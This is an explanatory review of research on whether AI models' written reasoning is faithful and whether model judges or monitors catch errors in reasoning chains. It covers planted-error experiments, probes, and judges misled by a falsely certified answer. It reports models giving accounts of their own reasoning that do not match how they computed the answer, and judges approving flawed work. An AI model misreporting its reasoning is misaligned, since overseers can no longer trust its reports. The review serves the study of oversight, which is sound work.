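A model that can calculate 5 + 8 may still accept 5 + 8 = 16 in a finished solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason inside four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the internal values, or *activations*, that represent the text. The researchers showed the models short word problems that require adding two single-digit numbers, each with a solution that gives the sum and repeats it as the final answer. The models had to say immediately, in one word, whether the solution was valid.

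The researchers compared the activations for sound and faulty versions to estimate which internal connections affected the verdict. Less than 0.1% of the connections accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. These included parts the researchers call *consistency heads*, which respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in the higher layers, after the comparison has taken place.

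The models could often spot a solution that gave 16 in one place and 13 in the other, but all four had great difficulty when both places gave 16. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, classified only 12% of these cases correctly, although it could calculate the sum every time. Copying activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised its accuracy by about 81 percentage points. A long chain usually contains errors of the kind these models missed, because later steps repeat the same wrong number.

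The experiment covers only tiny sums and small models, and its method of tracing connections is approximate. Unlike reasoning models, the models tested also had no chance to write out the sum again before answering.

Sun and colleagues tested whether an outside program could read the missed information directly. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on activations from just before Gemma 2 2B writes the result of a sum. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers, even though the model's answer was wrong in half of the examples. The probes could not predict the correct result from the early layers, where the two numbers to be added were already readable. This suggests that the probes were not simply doing the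 addition themselves, though the researchers think the model may hold only partial, noisy information about the right answer.

Probes trained to detect a mismatch identified wrong answers with over 90% accuracy on isolated sums and 80–90% on the steps of addition-only word problems. Probes trained only on isolated sums still reached about 85% on the word problems. Fixing errors was much harder than detecting them. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps a probe had correctly flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of them.

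These accuracies come from data in which about half the answers were wrong. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and one error, and a probe is right 90% of the time on both good and bad steps. It would flag about 11 steps and have a 90% chance of catching the error. An overseer would have much less to read, but about ten of the flags would be false alarms. The probes were also limited to the first digit of an addition in a fixed format. They need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

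### How reliable the best models are now

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025. Kelly and colleagues report more recent results, from November 2026. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and the models had no tools such as calculators. On a single try, the top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly. The same models got all four variants right on all four runs, 16 answers in total, for an average of 86% of the groups.

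The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so the questions aren't a fair sample of everyday work. Mistakes in reading images also account for 73% of the wrong answers. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions, the top five models got all 16 answers right in 92.5–98.3% of the groups. Such scores depend heavily on written reasoning. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score on these questions from 97.5% to 55.1%. But these questions are short tasks, and only three of the groups are plain arithmetic, so the results can't be used to determine *p* for a calculation with hundreds of steps.

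If each of the 16 answers failed independently at the single-try rate, the top five models would average about 60% instead of 86%. The failures are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models had little trouble with the other three. An overseer who reruns a calculation, or gives it to another model, will therefore catch errors that vary from run to run more often than errors that the models share.

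## Whether the written steps produced the answer

When a language model's written calculation ends in a wrong answer, a false step in it may not be the cause, though an overseer who finds one will usually assume it is. Suppose a model works through the black plastic figures, writes 7,000 × 60 = 42,000, and then reports that an intake of 34,700 ng is 8.3% of the limit. That percentage is right for a limit of 420,000 ng, so the model can't have got it from the false 42,000.

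A chain with no false step can also leave out what led the model to its answer. Suppose the person asking had said they expected about 8%, and the model then wrote a sound calculation that gave that figure. The calculation supports the figure, but it doesn't show whether the hint influenced the model's choice of formula and body weight.

A written step is *load-bearing* if the model relies on it, so that changing the step changes the model's conclusion. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. A load-bearing step can be part of an unfaithful chain. For example, a model could use the 42,000 it has written in every later line even though it didn't multiply the way the text describes. Researchers can find out whether a step is load-bearing by changing it, but they would have to look inside the model to confirm that a chain is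 faithful.

### How the tests began

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put worked examples before a multiple-choice question and arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). Models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short and asked for the answer at once, which they called early answering. In other trials, they added a mistake and had the model carry on. The effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Adding a mistake is a form of *error injection*, which means changing a correct chain in one known place to see whether a model or reader notices. Researchers also use it to test judges. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning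 in LLMs* (2024), Yee and colleagues studied how models recover from such errors. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a valid way to reach 95 but not the one the model had used.

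### Planting an error and letting the model continue

Tracing computations this way is slow, and so far it has covered only individual examples. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked only whether the text constrains the answer, which they could test thousands of times:

1. They took a question that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps.
2. They changed one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
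3. They deleted everything after the changed step.
4. They had the model continue from there and compared the new answer with the old one.

Suppose the original step is "She buys 3 more apples, so 5 + 3 = 8", and the edit changes it to "She buys 7 more apples, so 5 + 7 = 12". In *silent bypass*, the model continues with 8 and doesn't mention the change. In *self-correction*, it writes that the problem gives 3 apples, not 7. In *error propagation*, it continues with 12 and gets the wrong answer.

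The main model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles and reasoning tasks that earlier models did badly on). These questions gave 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
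|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the grade-school problems, the planted error changed the answer only about once in 25 tries. The model still had the question, and the arithmetic was simple enough for it to get right without the faulty step. On the harder problem sets, the error changed the answer far more often.

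The same pattern appears within MMLU, where all the questions have four options and Jia and Mu used the same kinds of edit throughout. Across 29 subjects, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". They regard this as their cleanest evidence, since neither the format nor the type of edit can explain the differences. The comparison doesn't separate hard questions from questions this particular model is bad at, and they use "difficulty" to mean difficulty for the model.

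Errors also carried through more often when they came early in the chain, at 33.5% for edits a quarter of the way in and 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way in. This is partly because an early edit leaves more of the work to do.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on all three collections, followed the planted error in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu suggest that such training teaches a model to check its own steps. But they edited the steps that this model writes after its main block of reasoning. It may already have worked out the answer by then, so those steps may have less effect on the answer.

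### Difficulty or type of edit?

The table's comparison is flawed because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators in the GSM8K chains but changed the wording in the other two collections, for instance by asserting a wrong option or negating a factual premise. Perhaps wrong statements affect Gemma's answers much more than wrong numbers do. To test this, they ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task.

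| Error propagation in Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Changed wording | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation is higher on the hard task for both types of edit, so difficulty matters. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and found that difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression explained, and type of edit for 0.8%.

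That split makes the type of edit look less important than it is. On multistep arithmetic, editing numbers instead of wording raises propagation by 46 percentage points, while moving from the easy task to the hard one with wording edits raises it by only 12. The 46-point difference has little effect on the regression because numerical edits to multistep arithmetic make up about 3% of the data. The difficulty scale is also odd, since it ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest task, yet wording edits propagated less often there than on MMLU.

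When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the other hard tasks, which involved logic and counting, the errors carried through in only 16–19% of cases. That was slightly less often than for wording edits, probably because the changed numbers mattered little to the reasoning. An error seems to carry through when the model can't easily solve the problem without the step and the edit damages something the rest of the solution uses. A wrong product in the middle of a long calculation usually meets both conditions. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did almost as much damage as doubling it.

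### How far to trust the labels

A program can check whether the final answer is right, but distinguishing silent bypass from self-correction takes judgement. In one continuation, the planted step gives the value of "not(True)" as True. The later steps use the correct value, False, without mentioning the error. The model may have ignored the error or corrected it without writing the correction down.

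Jia and Mu used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as the judge. When they had it reclassify the 15,336 continuations without propagation under four versions of its instructions, the share it labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, but their agreed labels matched the published ones on only 76.0%. In most of the mismatches, the people chose bypass and the judge had chosen self-correction. So models probably correct planted errors openly less often than the table suggests.

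The propagation figures don't depend on the judge's instructions, and the human labels matched the published ones on 96.2% of the sample. All the disagreements were in BIG-Bench Hard. The two labelers reclassified 14 of the 35 continuations there that an automatic rule had counted as propagation. They labeled these as bypass because the rule had misread answers given as words or option letters. In a random part of the sample, they found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the published labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%. So the order of the three collections holds, but the 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably much too high. Multistep arithmetic has whole-number answers, which a program can score more reliably, though the human check did not cover the numerical edits there.

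### Larger models

Jia and Mu's three models are all small. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models, including some of the largest. They took the start of a correct GSM8K solution, falsified the result of one equation, and had each model finish the solution. Each model received 100 problems.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 96% with the correct opening to 61% with the falsified one. GPT 5.2's fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 3 Flash's did not fall. In one problem, the planted line was 40 − 7 = $89. Gemini's response labeled the line a typo, recalculated the result as $33 and reached the right total. In another problem, the much smaller GPT 4o-mini did not correct 42 + 14 = 54 and used 54 through to the end.

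The 35-point loss for Llama is much larger than the 12.4% propagation that Jia and Mu measured for the same model on the same kind of problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied reference solutions instead of the model's own chains, and a model may be more likely to rely on a partial solution it is given than on one it generated.

Their results fit the idea that errors carry through to the answer when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do, since grade-school problems are easy for the largest models. They don't show how those models would respond to a planted error in a calculation they could not redo from the question.

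### The answer on the last line

In many error-injection studies, the model receives a finished chain that ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that such studies partly measure where the answer is written. If an edit damages that final line, the model gives a wrong answer, and the researcher concludes that the last steps did the important reasoning.

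Garcia divided GSM8K solutions into thirds and corrupted one third at a time. With the solutions intact, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer 97% of the time. Corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference, but corrupting the last third cut accuracy to 21%. When Garcia removed only the sentence that states the answer, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third cut it most, by about 6 points. A study modelled on that of Lanham and colleagues would thus reach different conclusions about the same reasoning, depending on whether the solutions included the sentence that states the answer.

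A more direct test kept all the steps correct and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. The models then had to state the answer.

| Model | Gave the right answer | Gave the wrong answer from the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

Conversely, with corrupted steps and a correct last line, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time. The answer's position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when that answer came at the end of the chain (in a milder version of the test than the one in the table), but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question.

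Some of Garcia's comparisons have problems. Replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence cut Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27% before any corruption, so its later results are hard to interpret. An earlier replacement sentence led two models to put a minus sign in front of many of their answers. The last-line effect is too large to be an artefact of this kind, and it appeared in several families of small models, but it was almost absent in the one 32-billion-parameter model Garcia tested.

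Jia and Mu delete everything after the edit, including the original answer line, so the model can't simply copy that answer. But one of their five wording edits asserts a wrong answer, which is then the last text before the model continues. That edit had the highest propagation rate of the five on MMLU, at 31.0%, and the effect that Garcia describes may account for some of this.

Propagation also rises with difficulty for edits that don't state an answer. When a factual premise was negated, propagation rose from 8.5% on MMLU to 32.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, the steepest rise of the five edits. Changed numbers, which don't normally state an answer either, produced the jump from 3.9% to 64.5%. Edits that asserted a wrong number in GSM8K chains changed Gemma's answer only 6.5% of the time, although Jia and Mu note that Llama tended to follow them. A model that can continue calculating seems less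 likely to adopt a stated answer than one that must answer immediately.

If a finished chain ends by stating the answer, researchers can't support a claim about which part of it produced the answer unless they have controlled for that ending. Garcia proposes three controls: asking the question with no chain, recording where the chain states the answer, and corrupting every part of the chain instead of only one.

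The timing of the reply also explains why *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict Jia and Mu. It found that the same model, Gemma-2-9B, depended heavily on its steps on GSM8K. Ye, Wong and colleagues measured the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best alternative. A wrong step, such as 15 × 2 = 32, shrank that gap by 61.5% on average. But they read the scores immediately after the wrong step, with the rest of the chain cut off, so some of the loss may come from the missing steps. Jia and Mu let the model go on writing, and it nearly always recovered. A wrong number can therefore affect the answer a model would give at that moment without affecting its final answer.

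Ye and colleagues found the opposite effect in a logic task about invented categories. Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly, and corrupting a step increased its confidence in the right answer.

### Steps that seem to do nothing

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them large, by deleting one sentence at a time from their chains and asking for the answer again. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer 4.8% of the time and GPT-5.4's 8.8% of the time. For the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B (a smaller version of R1), the figures were 87.5% and 91.3%. They conclude that most large models write "decorative" steps, and that only reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model use its steps.

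The low figures are weaker evidence than they look. The question and all the other sentences remained available to the model, so a capable model could solve the problem again or read the answer from a later sentence, as Garcia's models did. The model may have needed a sentence to write the rest of the chain, even if it can answer without that sentence once the rest is written.

Some of the high figures may also be inflated by missing or misread replies. In a related test, Basu and Chakraborty showed o4-mini a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, and asked whether the review was positive or negative. The model gave its original answer 1.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so many replies were probably missing or misread. After Basu and Chakraborty fixed the program that extracts answers, one of the figures for Claude Opus fell from 73% to 3.5%. The contrast between reasoning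 models and the others may be real, but these numbers don't establish its size.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, asked when a model settles on its answer. They studied nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose activations they could read. At the end of each step, they estimated the probability the model already assigned internally to the correct answer and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal estimate and the text matched on 61.9% of steps on average, but the match rate depended heavily on the task. The lowest rate, 4%, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task.

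Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected were steps written after the model's answer already seemed to be settled. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring steps did. Much of that text apparently did not contribute to the answer.

Garcia's results seem to point the other way. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own GSM8K chains and asked for the answer, the model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end, so it clearly did not have the answer from the start. Both findings can hold if a model works towards an answer over several steps, settles on it before the end and then writes more steps that add nothing. The tasks also differ, since Li and colleagues included planning puzzles and multiple-choice questions. Their method follows only the correct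 answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one, which is what someone overseeing a faulty calculation would most like to know.

### When unfaithfulness matters

A reader can check a published calculation as an argument without knowing how the answer was produced. For example, 7,000 × 60 is 420,000 whether a toxicologist or a language model wrote the line, and whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. If the inputs are right and every step follows, the conclusion holds, even if the model chose it before writing any steps. If the conclusion rests on a false step, the argument fails, and an overseer without an answer key has no reason to believe the answer, though it might still be right. Checking the argument is usually enough for someone who has to decide whether to ban a product.

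Unfaithfulness matters more to someone who wants to correct the model. Fixing the false line in a chain like the one that opened this section, with 42,000 followed by 8.3%, would not change the answer. If a model reached a wrong answer by some means other than its written steps, fixing the error in those steps might improve the explanation without correcting the answer.

Whether the written steps produced the answer also matters for predicting what the model will do next. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a poor guide to which sums it will get wrong. Similarly, if the model didn't use the method it wrote down, one sound calculation about a spatula is little evidence of how it will handle the next product.

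Choices are harder to check than arithmetic. A reader can judge whether it is reasonable to assume a 60 kg adult and use a particular formula for intake, but the text can't show whether the model made those choices because they led to the figure the client expected. The same problem arises with human authors. Nothing in the six lines of the black plastic calculation could confirm or refute Gelman's guess about why the authors had not rechecked their number. Faithfulness matters much more to someone checking whether a model has a hidden aim than to someone checking a sum.

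Evidence suggests that in long calculations, the answer does depend on the written steps. Sinha and colleagues found that models could add far longer lists of numbers when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that can't do a calculation without writing it out has to take most of its intermediate results from the text. A false line in such a calculation is therefore more likely to have caused the wrong answer than a false line in a grade-school problem, which the model could have solved without the written steps.

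## What judges and readers check in a well-written solution

Checking an argument works only if the checker reads the steps. A judge given the six lines of the black plastic calculation could multiply 7,000 by 60 and find the missing zero. It could also calculate the percentage its own way and compare results, or approve the calculation because it is orderly and each line agrees with the one before. Telling a judge to check every step doesn't guarantee that it will. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers change the steps and the final answer separately and see which change affects the verdict.

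### A score that relies on a judge

To measure what a model can do, developers often have it attempt each problem many times and calculate *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts ends in the right answer. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem are right, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong, and the score is the average over all problems. This score counts a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, so Wen and colleagues proposed *CoT-Pass@k*, which counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a judge approves its chain of reasoning. Here *c* is the number of attempts that pass both tests. If a model makes four attempts and two are right, Pass@2 is 5/6. If the judge rejects one of the two right attempts, CoT-Pass@2 is 1/2.

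The judge's instructions are to analyse the solution step by step and report calculation, logical and conceptual errors, and omissions, even if the final answer is correct. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges do this. They used 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two small Qwen3.5 models for competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered copies of each solution. Three models judged every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

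| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | R1-distill accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle of the chain changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted, right answer put back | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

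Changing a number in the chain made no measurable difference to any of the judges. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. They accepted more of the solutions in which the wrong answer also appeared throughout the chain, even though those contained more false statements. R1-distill, the small model that Wen and colleagues had used as their judge, accepted most solutions of every kind.

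V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 also seem to have roughly estimated the right answer. When the wrong number appeared throughout the solution, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of answers within 1% of the right value, but only 26% of those more than double it. The black plastic result, 83% instead of 8.3%, would fall into the group that judges reject more often.

Other results from the audit show that the chain does affect judges' verdicts. Qwen3.6 approved about 95% of the right-answer solutions by recent models, but only 62% of those by the older Qwen2.5 models. The answers were right in both cases, so the difference must come from the chains, though the approval rates don't show whether the rejected chains were unsound.

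This difference affects what CoT-Pass@k can measure. With 64 attempts per problem, the judge lowered the older models' scores by an average of 19.7 points and the recent models' by 4.1. The recent models' drop is small partly because a problem loses its credit at *k* = 64 only if the judge rejects every attempt with a right answer. Wen and colleagues defended their choice of judge by showing that it agreed with larger judges, but Taşaltı and colleagues point out that two judges that both rely on the final answer will agree for that reason.

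### Could the changed number pass for a typo?

A more charitable explanation for the unchanged acceptance rates is that many of these errors were probably harmless. The program altered one number and left everything after it alone, so the later steps still used the original value and the answer was still right. A reader might take the altered number for a typo. The competition solutions were also very long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used each altered number, and some of the numbers may have been in side remarks or abandoned attempts.

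Taşaltı and colleagues reply that this can't explain why two judges accepted more solutions when the wrong answer ran through the whole chain. That is true, but the result shows only that those judges are more likely to accept a solution when its chain and answer agree. It doesn't show that they missed the single altered number. Still, the instructions asked for calculation errors even in solutions with right answers, so a judge that noticed the number and followed the instructions should have objected. On the most cautious reading, approval by these judges gives an overseer very little information about whether a long chain contains a wrong number.

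Judges can notice one wrong number if they know where to look. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct mathematics solutions with a median of 13 steps and had a model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from the steps before. They showed a judge that step and the steps leading up to it. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93% of the rewrites in which only a number had changed. It did worst, at 81%, on rewrites that changed much of the wording but still sounded plausible.

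The task was much harder when the judges received the whole chain and had to find the bad step themselves.

| Judge | Noticed an error in faulty chains | Named the exact step | Reported an error in sound chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The last column makes the first one much less impressive. Suppose an overseer gives o4-mini 100 such chains, 30 of which contain an error. At these rates, it would flag 28 of the faulty chains and 28 of the 70 sound ones. It would correctly identify the faulty step in only about 20 of those 56 cases. When the judges missed the exact step, they were often close, and on average they pointed slightly too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge stops at the first step that looks suspicious.

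These chains were much shorter than those in the audit, and the judges and the method of planting errors also differed. So the studies don't establish that length makes a changed number hard to notice, although the contrast between judging one step and judging a whole chain suggests that it does.

### What happens when the judge has the answer

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. The 237 physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues contain only natural errors, and most of the experiments on them test the judges, which the researchers call monitors. Eight models checked the solutions under several conditions. In one they saw only the problem and the solution, and in another they also saw the reference answer, with a warning that it was unverified. In a third they were told that the answer was known to be correct, but that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

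The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty chains a judge flags and the share of sound chains it passes. A judge that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. Across the eight judges, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. Exact localisation, the share of faulty chains in which the judge identified the faulty step, rose only from 0.261 to 0.379.

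Most of the gain in balanced accuracy didn't require reading the steps. A program that only compared the final answer with the reference answer would score 0.888 on these solutions. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and miss all 24 with right answers but faulty reasoning, and it wouldn't identify the wrong step in any of them.

The judges' results show the same division. When they had the certified answer, the share of faulty chains they caught rose by 30 percentage points among chains with a wrong final answer. It fell by 8 points among those with a right one, though the margin of error includes no change. There were only 24 faulty chains with a right answer, and in 22 of them the error did not undermine the argument for that answer, so this is weak evidence about decisive errors that leave the answer right. Together, the results suggest that the certified answer helped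 the judges check the conclusion much more than the reasoning.

Judges with the certified answer also flagged a step after the first error more often, in 35% of faulty chains compared with 21%. This would be expected if they worked backwards from the chain's wrong answer. An overseer who followed such a flag would often arrive at a step that inherits the error.

### Certifying the wrong answer

In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept the chains the same and changed only the answer the judge was told to trust. They took 82 chains with wrong answers and presented each chain's own wrong answer as the certified one. The seven judges in this test flagged these chains 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer.

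The false certificate even made judges pass chains whose errors they had found before. In 177 cases, a judge without the answer had correctly identified the wrong step. The same judge passed 1% of those chains when given the true answer and 55% when given the chain's own wrong answer.

The reverse happened with sound chains. For 50 of them, the researchers certified another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct, and flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked as wrong a mid-derivation step that the experts had found no fault with, rather than just reporting that the answers differed.

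A reliable reference answer is good evidence that a chain with a different answer contains an error, but reference answers are not always reliable. Of 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. An overseer without a reference answer may still have a figure in mind. If the overseer gives the judge that figure as if it were established, the judge could approve a wrong calculation that happens to agree with it.

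### Strong and weak judges

An average over eight judges hides large differences between them. These are their results without the answer:

| Judge | Faulty chains flagged | Sound chains passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 74% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 54% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.632 |
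| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 |

V4-Flash looks like the best judge to anyone who counts only the errors it catches, but it flagged almost every chain. Fable 5 missed about a quarter of the faulty chains and raised few false alarms, so its flags would be worth following up. Any general statement that models can't judge reasoning has to allow for a range this wide. (Kimi K3 ran with little written reasoning to save money, and its score may understate what it can do.)

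Giving the judges the certified answer hid much of this difference. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the errors in chains with wrong answers, and Fable 5 caught 99%. An evaluation using only such chains would show the two as nearly equal.

Certifying a wrong answer as correct also misled the stronger judges. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer chains in that comparison when it was given no answer, but 19% when the chain's own answer was certified as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%.

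Judges also did slightly worse when they received one step at a time and couldn't see the later ones. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.614, and exact localisation fell to 0.196. The lower scores have at least two possible causes. Seeing the end of a solution may help a judge spot an earlier error, and a judge that gives a verdict on every step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

However, judges do not only compare final answers. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade mathematics answers against a reference, it gave credit to eight solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, apparently because of the reasoning up to that point.

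### How a fluent chain affects the verdict

If judges weigh a chain by how well it reads, showing them more reasoning could make them less accurate. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges decide whether an answer was right, with and without the chain that led to it. Qwen3-8B had answered 23% of one set of factual questions correctly. As a judge, Qwen3-14B accepted 58% of those answers without the chains and 84% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate instead fell from 43% to 19% with the chains, apparently because they helped it see where the answers had gone wrong.

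The difference between weak and strong judges was less clear on grade-school arithmetic. Qwen3-8B answered 470 of 500 problems correctly, leaving 30 wrong answers for the judges to catch.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted without the chain | Wrong answers accepted with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
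| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Qwen3-14B's agreement with the true labels nevertheless rose from 73% to 94%, because nearly all the answers were right and it was now accepting nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the right ones, even when shown the chain. The judges in this study had to give a verdict without first writing out their own reasoning, which is a serious handicap in arithmetic. Reasoning models that check the working first would probably do better.

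Which model wrote the chain also mattered. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and chains, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the chains. Tu and colleagues suggest that its chains seem plausible even when the answer is wrong.

To separate fluency from truth, one experiment interrupted the chains for factual questions with four true but irrelevant sentences of common knowledge, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the sentences came at the start of the chain, and to 39% when they came at the end. When all four sentences were false, the rates were 23% and 36%. So interrupting the chain had a large effect on GPT-4o, but whether the added sentences were true had little. Truth made more difference to Qwen3-8B, which accepted 91% of answers with untouched chains, 61% when the true sentences came first, and 48% when the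 false ones did.

An irrelevant sentence about astronomy is a poor reason to reject an answer. If a break in the flow lowers a judge's confidence this much, smooth text probably raises it, even though the errors in a model's long calculation usually occur in smooth text.

### Missing steps and missing arguments

A judge could find a changed number on the page, but other flaws leave nothing there to find. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built mathematics solutions with right answers and bad reasoning. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed from the question a fact that the solution relied on, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws.

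The nine models could solve the original problems at least 94.7% of the time, and they recognised at least 97.4% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong. When the answer was right, OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 52% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83%. The models marked down most circular arguments, but all nine did poorly at spotting deleted steps.

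The models' written reasoning often suggests that they approved a flawed solution because they had solved the problem themselves and found the same answer. To test whether the answer influenced the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four openly available models had approved and raised the final answer by one. The verdict changed in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The new verdicts were correct, since a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, but the changes show that the right answer had helped get the flawed reasoning approved.

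Not all of these solutions are clearly bad. In the example the paper prints, Jeff owns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and other invented laws, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. According to the paper, the model credited the solution with an equation that was never there. But the solution does state the equation in words, as 20 trucks plus double that number of cars making 60, and a teacher might reasonably give that at least some credit.

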